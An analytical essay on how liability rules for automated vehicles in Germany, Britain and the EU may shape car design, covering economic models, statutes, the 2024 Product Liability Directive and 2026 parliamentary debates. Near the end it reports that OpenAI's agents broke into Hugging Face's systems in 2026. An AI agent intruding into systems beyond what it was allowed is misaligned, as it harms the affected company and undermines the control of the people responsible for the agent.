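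In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020), the lawmaker also makes a choice, setting standards of care for people and machines. The manufacturer chooses how good its sensors will be, and human drivers then decide how carefully to drive. After a crash, each side bears a share of the loss that rises with the standard it had to meet and falls with the care it took. If both took equal care, the manufacturer bears half the loss when the standards are equal, but 83% when its standard is five times the driver's.

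In simulations by Di and colleagues, people drive less carefully around autonomous cars than around one another, and they become more careless as the cars' sensors improve. A much stricter standard for the manufacturer leads to better sensors and worse human driving. The lawmaker does best to be stricter with people while autonomous cars are rare and stricter with the manufacturer once these cars make up more than about half the traffic. Di and colleagues chose the model's numbers partly to make it solvable, so the turning point is not a forecast. The results support the general idea that liability rules influence technology, but every automated car in the model drives itself completely, and the manufacturer chooses only its sensors.

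Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, come closer to the choice between Type-1 and Type-2, because the manufacturer in their model decides how much of the driving the machine can do. In their opening example, a person must intervene in 60% of situations with a low-autonomy system and 20% with a high-autonomy one. Each intervention requires effort that the user values at 40. People who rarely have to intervene are less attentive, so the expected harm per intervention is 20 with low autonomy and 30 with high autonomy. The low-autonomy system costs 5 to develop and the high-autonomy system costs 25. A quarter of users are naive and ignore the harm their inattention may cause. If the manufacturer sets a price these users will pay, 16 for low autonomy and 32 for high, its profits are as follows.

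| System | Profit if the user pays for harm | Profit if the manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 11 | −1 |
| High autonomy | 7 | 1 |

Making the manufacturer pay changes its preference from low to high autonomy, much as Bertolini and Riccaboni predict. (The profit of 11 is slightly too high, because users who foresee the harm would pay only 14 for the low-autonomy system. This reduces the profit to 9 but does not change the ranking.) However, the manufacturer earns 2 by raising the price of the high-autonomy system to 42 and selling only to the three quarters of users who are not naive. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that manufacturer liability can increase autonomy while slowing its spread.

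Bertolini and Riccaboni do not apply the higher price to the low-autonomy system. Users who are not naive would pay 26 for it, so the profit is 0.75 × (26 − 0.6 × 20) − 5 = 5.5. That is more than the manufacturer can earn from high autonomy at either price, so with these numbers a liable manufacturer would build the less autonomous system after all. In their general model, a larger share of liability can still lead the manufacturer to invest more in autonomy, but the example shows that this depends on how it sets prices.

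Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, study a machine that can operate in autonomous or manual mode. They think such machines may remain common even when the technology is mature, as autopilots have in aviation, because engineers will know of conditions that the software handles badly. The manufacturer is liable in autonomous mode and the user in manual mode, under either strict liability or negligence. Langlais and Li find that no combination of these rules is always best for output, research and welfare. In their model, however, road and weather conditions determine the mode, rather than the owner.

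None of these models has a buyer who enjoys driving choose between a car with a steering wheel and one without, so the selection effect as Bertolini and Riccaboni describe it remains a conjecture. The models do make it plausible that liability affects how much manufacturers invest and how many cars they sell, and they give some reasons to doubt that manufacturer liability speeds adoption.

### What the market can show

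In states such as California and Arizona, carmakers sell driver-supervised systems and Waymo runs driverless taxis under the same state liability law. A liability rule therefore does not by itself determine which kind of car a country gets. It might still affect how common each kind is, and since Bertolini and Riccaboni mostly write of "favouring" one kind, they may need only this weaker claim.

The American experience suggests that design may also influence liability. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) reports that carmakers say the driver is fully responsible when a supervised system fails, because the system requires constant human oversight. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla likewise said that its Autopilot still needed an alert driver. Robertson thinks the carmakers are probably wrong, and that product liability law allows courts to divide responsibility, partly because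 carmakers' marketing encouraged drivers to trust these systems. But while the question is unsettled, a manufacturer worried about liability may see an advantage in keeping a driver it can blame. Bertolini and Riccaboni expect the opposite when the manufacturer must always pay.

Waymo does not fit neatly into either branch of their argument. It develops the driving system and also runs the taxi service, so much the same firm could be liable whether the law names the owner or the manufacturer. Its business depends on not paying a driver, so it has enough reason to do without one under any liability rule.

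Europe in 2025 looked closer to the Type-1 prediction. Mercedes-Benz had introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 as an optional system that takes over in some motorway traffic. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA was still testing its self-driving minibuses in Hamburg with safety drivers on board. This could be because liability on drivers and owners favoured Type-1, or because driverless taxis were harder to approve, more expensive to develop or short of investors. The liability rules alone cannot explain why the United States, where drivers also face liability, moved sooner to driverless taxis.

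Today's cars are also hard to use as evidence because Bertolini and Riccaboni's two predictions concern cars that can drive themselves everywhere, with or without controls. A supervised car has a steering wheel because its software cannot manage alone, so its popularity is weak evidence of what owners or manufacturers would choose if the software could. A better test would compare sales of the same fully capable car, with and without controls, in countries with similar safety rules but different rules on who is liable.

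## National laws and the case for one European rule

Germany legislated for automated driving in 2017 and Britain in 2018, before Bertolini and Riccaboni wrote their article. They ask whether either law names one party who always pays the victim, and which kind of automation it encourages. They conclude that neither law creates a true one-stop shop and that both favour Type-1 automation. Britain had left the European Union by the time the article appeared, so Germany is their only example of a member state.

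### Germany's law of 2017

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to let drivers hand over the driving to the car. The driver can look away from the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals or when conditions have obviously become unsuitable. The car must detect when a person is needed and give enough warning, and the driver must be able to override the automated system or switch it off at any time. The car must also record when control passes between it and the driver, when it signals the driver to take over and when it has a technical fault.

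The amendment did not change the basis of liability. The driver pays if at fault, and the owner (strictly the keeper, who is usually the same person) pays regardless of fault. For accidents in automated mode, the law caps compensation at €10 million for personal harm and €2 million for property damage. After paying, the owner may sue the manufacturer for a defect.

Bertolini and Riccaboni object that the duty to stay ready makes liability depend on fault again. People are bad at supervising machines, which is one reason to automate driving. A driver who is lawfully looking away needs several seconds' warning, so courts must either excuse nearly every distracted driver or demand so much attention that the function is hardly worth using.

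Bertolini and Riccaboni think the German law of 2017 favours Type-1 through both its technical requirements and its liability rules. But the technical requirements are enough by themselves, since a car that the driver can override at any time needs controls, whoever pays for accidents. The law is therefore poor evidence that liability selects technology.

### Britain's law of 2018

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The Act applied to vehicles that a minister had listed as capable of driving safely without a person monitoring them, at least in some circumstances. The insurer must compensate other road users and the person in the driver's seat, whom ordinary third-party insurance does not cover. It can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

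The insurer, however, owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let it drive itself at the wrong time. A policy may also exclude harm to an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

Bertolini and Riccaboni expect insurers to invoke misuse in most accidents in self-driving mode. They fear some victims will go unpaid or give up their claims, and that the country may need a special fund for them. They also think the duty to update falls on the wrong party. People put off updates on their phones even when safety depends on them, whereas a manufacturer could install the software overnight or stop the car until it was safe to continue.

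### What victims can claim under the two laws

The objection about updates is a good one, but the fear for victims does not fit the British Act. Suppose Marco had ignored a critical update before Clara's car ran into Paolo's van in Birmingham. Section 2 would make Clara's insurer liable to Paolo, and the exceptions would not affect him because they concern only insured people and the person in charge. After paying Paolo, the insurer could try to recover the money from Marco, who might also get nothing for his own injuries. Bertolini and Riccaboni describe these provisions correctly but draw a conclusion that conflicts with them.

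Section 2 applies only while the car drives itself, although Bertolini and Riccaboni say the British insurer pays whichever mode the car was in. If Marco was driving, Paolo must show that Marco was at fault. Paolo may therefore have to find out whether Marco or the car was driving, even though he would claim from the same insurer either way. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, also pointed out in 2022 that victims of uninsured automated vehicles lacked clear protection.

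In Munich, Paolo would not need to know which mode the car was in. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper liable for harm from the car's operation, with few defences apart from force majeure. When two vehicles collide, a court may divide the loss according to what each contributed, but a van standing in traffic will usually have contributed little or nothing. European motor insurance law also guarantees Paolo the right to sue Clara's insurer directly. So for someone in Paolo's position, Bertolini and Riccaboni are wrong to say that German victims are worse off than British ones because it is less clear whom they should sue.

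| Injured person | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Paolo, while the car drives itself | Clara's insurer pays without proof of fault | Clara's insurer pays without proof of fault |
| Paolo, while Marco drives | Clara's insurer pays without proof of fault | Clara's insurer pays if Marco was at fault |
| Marco, while the car drives itself | Usually no claim on Clara's insurer | Clara's insurer pays, subject to the exceptions |

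Bertolini and Riccaboni are right about the last row. German compulsory insurance covers harm to others, so Marco would have to claim against the manufacturer and prove a defect, or rely on insurance of his own.

Both laws are closer to a one-stop shop than Bertolini and Riccaboni acknowledge. The victim has an obvious party to claim from, and disputes about misuse or defects mostly come later, in recourse claims. German law in particular resembles their proposal to make the owner always pay. Their stronger criticism is that the manufacturer contributes only if somebody sues it.

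### Driverless vehicles become legal

In 2021 Germany allowed vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas. A technical supervisor, who may be remote, must be able to switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and have insurance that also covers the supervisor, and remains strictly liable for accidents. Germany made Type-2 vehicles lawful without requiring manufacturers to be the first to pay for accidents.

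Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the minister's list with a system of authorisation. Some vehicles will need a "user-in-charge", a person able to take over, which suits a private Type-1 car. Others will run without one, under a licensed operator. For every authorised vehicle, a company such as the manufacturer or software developer must answer to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution if the car runs a red light while driving itself. After an accident, the insurer still pays first. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

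These laws removed legal barriers to Type-2, but neither adopted the liability rule that Bertolini and Riccaboni expect to favour it. The British Act may also make Type-1 more attractive, because users face less risk of criminal liability. The company behind the car is responsible for the machine's driving, so it has little reason to remove the steering wheel merely to prevent the user's mistakes.

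### Why the authors want Europe to decide

Bertolini and Riccaboni base their case for European legislation on the selection effect. If member states legislate separately, they will choose different rules, and manufacturers will face national markets that favour different cars. Bertolini and Riccaboni therefore argue that the EU should adopt one rule, preferably in a law specifically for automated vehicles, since they do not think revising the Product Liability Directive would be enough.

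Bertolini and Riccaboni argue for a single European rule but do not say whether it should make the owner or the manufacturer pay. This is defensible if the choice between Type-1 and Type-2 is a political one. But a European rule could satisfy their argument and still favour the less desirable kind of car.

Their evidence that countries will choose differently is also weak. They describe both Germany and Britain as leaning towards Type-1, and both countries have since opened their roads to driverless vehicles while keeping the victim's claim on the owner's insurance. France, Germany and Italy have had different liability rules for decades, and the market for ordinary cars has not obviously split. But ordinary cars all need a driver, so liability rules could not have affected whether they had a steering wheel.

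How far the market splits will depend partly on the cost of developing a second version. Suppose a version without controls costs €200 million to develop and get approved. That is €100 per car if the manufacturer sells two million, but €4,000 if it sells 50,000. A small country with an unusual rule might therefore never get the car its law was supposed to favour. It would then import the version designed for its neighbours, and its buyers might pay more for insurance.

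Cars also cross borders. European courts generally apply the law of the country where the harm occurred, so Clara's Italian car falls under German rules when it crashes in Munich. This weakens each country's influence on design. It also gives insurers and manufacturers a reason to want common rules, even if liability has no effect on technology.

One argument against a single European rule is that different national rules allow experiment. Bertolini and Riccaboni accept national differences in the rules for testing prototypes, and the case for them in liability seems at least as good, because economic models give conflicting results about which rule works better. If countries tried different liability rules, their experience could show whether the selection effect exists. A single rule would prevent that comparison, and any mistake in it would affect every country it covered.

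Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, gives a reason not to wait for the results. Once courts and businesses have adapted to national rules, countries resist giving them up, as the EU found when its attempt at a common sales law failed. He says Germany's 2021 law could become entrenched in this way. This is a serious objection to leaving the matter alone for decades. But European laws are hard to replace too, and the 1985 directive lasted almost forty years before the EU adopted a successor. Because so little is known about the effects on technology, it would be safer to guarantee victims a direct and simple claim throughout Europe first, and let countries differ for a while on who finally bears the cost.

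### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has instead reformed its liability rules for all products. Member states must transpose Directive (EU) 2024/2853 by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will still govern cars sold earlier.

The new directive treats software as a product. A digital service that a car needs in order to work, such as a continuous supply of traffic data, can count as a component. The manufacturer may be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. This partly addresses the complaint about Britain's update rule, although the manufacturer may still avoid liability if it supplied an update that the owner did not install.

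Claimants also get help proving their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

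These rules matter for recourse because an insurer that has paid the victim can take over the victim's claim. Suppose the car drove straight into a clearly visible van and Clara's insurer paid Paolo €8,000. The insurer might now persuade a court to presume a defect without first spending €15,000 on experts. In the model, this would lower E, the fraction the owner fails to recover.

Liability still requires a defect, and manufacturers can still use the development-risk defence. Courts will judge that defence by what the manufacturer could have discovered up to the time the product left its control, which may be years after the sale if the manufacturer keeps updating the software. The law also continues to exclude compensation for damage to the defective car itself and to property used only for work.

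Bertolini expects the reform to change little. He says the presumptions mostly repeat what national courts had already worked out, and that litigation will remain too expensive for everyday claims. He concedes that more claims may succeed if courts apply the presumptions effectively. He may be too pessimistic about cars, because the claimant will often be an insurer with many similar cases. It will take some years of court decisions to tell whether he is right.

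### Bertolini's proposal for high-risk AI

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have kept national fault-based rules but made them easier to use, through disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and a presumption, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal probably made little difference to people like Paolo, who in many countries can already claim from an owner or insurer without proving fault.

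Bertolini wrote his study in July 2025 for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, while the Commission was still considering withdrawal. He compares four options:

| Option | What the EU would do | Bertolini's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withdraw the proposal | Undesirable, because national rules would multiply |
| 2 | Adopt it unchanged | Worse, because it would also block a better law later |
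| 3 | Make operators of high-risk AI liable unless they disprove fault | An acceptable compromise |
| 4 | Make them strictly liable | The best option |

Under Option 4, the operator is whoever controls the AI system and benefits from its use. Bertolini would allow force majeure as a defence and perhaps an exception for a victim who was completely reckless. The operator could insure itself and seek recourse from its suppliers. Compensation would be uncapped, and a buyer could also claim for damage to the AI product itself.

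His study begins with a single operator, but he ends up preferring to hold two parties liable, each for its own activities: the "provider", who puts the system on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", who uses it professionally. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act, which regulates the safety of AI systems. He argues that it will always be clear which of them the victim was dealing with. This is less clear when a taxi that one company operates with another company's software hits a bystander.

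Whether the regime would cover cars depends on how the EU drafted it. Bertolini uses driverless cars as examples, and the AI Act's definition of high-risk systems includes safety components of products that need outside approval under certain EU laws, including those on motor vehicles, so driving software should normally qualify. But most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to vehicles, which have their own approval rules. Option 4 could still use the definition, but Option 3 would fit cars badly because it bases fault on those duties.

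If the regime did cover cars, it would settle much of what the 2020 article left open. Clara uses her car privately, so she is not a deployer, and Paolo would claim from the provider, probably the carmaker. After a crash with a driverless taxi, he would claim from the company operating it. Bertolini and Riccaboni's reasoning implies that making the carmaker pay should favour Type-2. But the provider would pay only for harm the AI system caused, not for Marco's own driving, so it would have less reason to remove his steering wheel. Paolo would also have to establish who was driving, which a one-stop shop was supposed to make unnecessary.

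The 2020 article called for a law on automated vehicles alone. Bertolini still thinks separate rules for each class of technology are better in principle, and he mentions traffic accidents as a case where the law should clarify how several parties share responsibility. He accepts the broader category of high-risk AI because the AI Act already uses it and many separate laws would take longer to write.

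### European policy in 2026

The EU has harmonised the approval of automated vehicles more than liability for them. Botsch and Huber (2026), in *Expected impact of the deployment of Automated Vehicles in the EU*, describe a 2022 regulation on automated driving systems that gives Europe common technical rules, though member states must still adapt their own laws. The policy options they assess for Parliament include a harmonised European framework with coordinated national legislation.

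Governments have started to coordinate permits. The Council of the EU, in *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026), reported that more than ten member states would sign a declaration on 8 June. They planned to work towards common criteria for testbed access and mutual recognition of approvals, and the Commission set aside €20 million for digital infrastructure. The note does not mention liability, which Bertolini and Riccaboni had wanted Europe to deal with rather than testing rules.

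The European Parliament discussed AI liability again on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI governance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted new EU legislation. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the liability directive "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back, while the Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

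The immediate concern was AI agents, which act on computer systems with little supervision. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also links the renewed interest in liability to recent incidents involving agents. A law written for such cases might not suit road accidents, where victims can already claim from insurers and the harder problem is recourse against the manufacturer.

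Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act sets safety duties but does not give accident victims a right to compensation. Bringing back the old directive would do little for road accidents either. It would help claimants prove fault, but it would not specify one party who must pay, and Bertolini ranked adopting it unchanged below having no directive at all.
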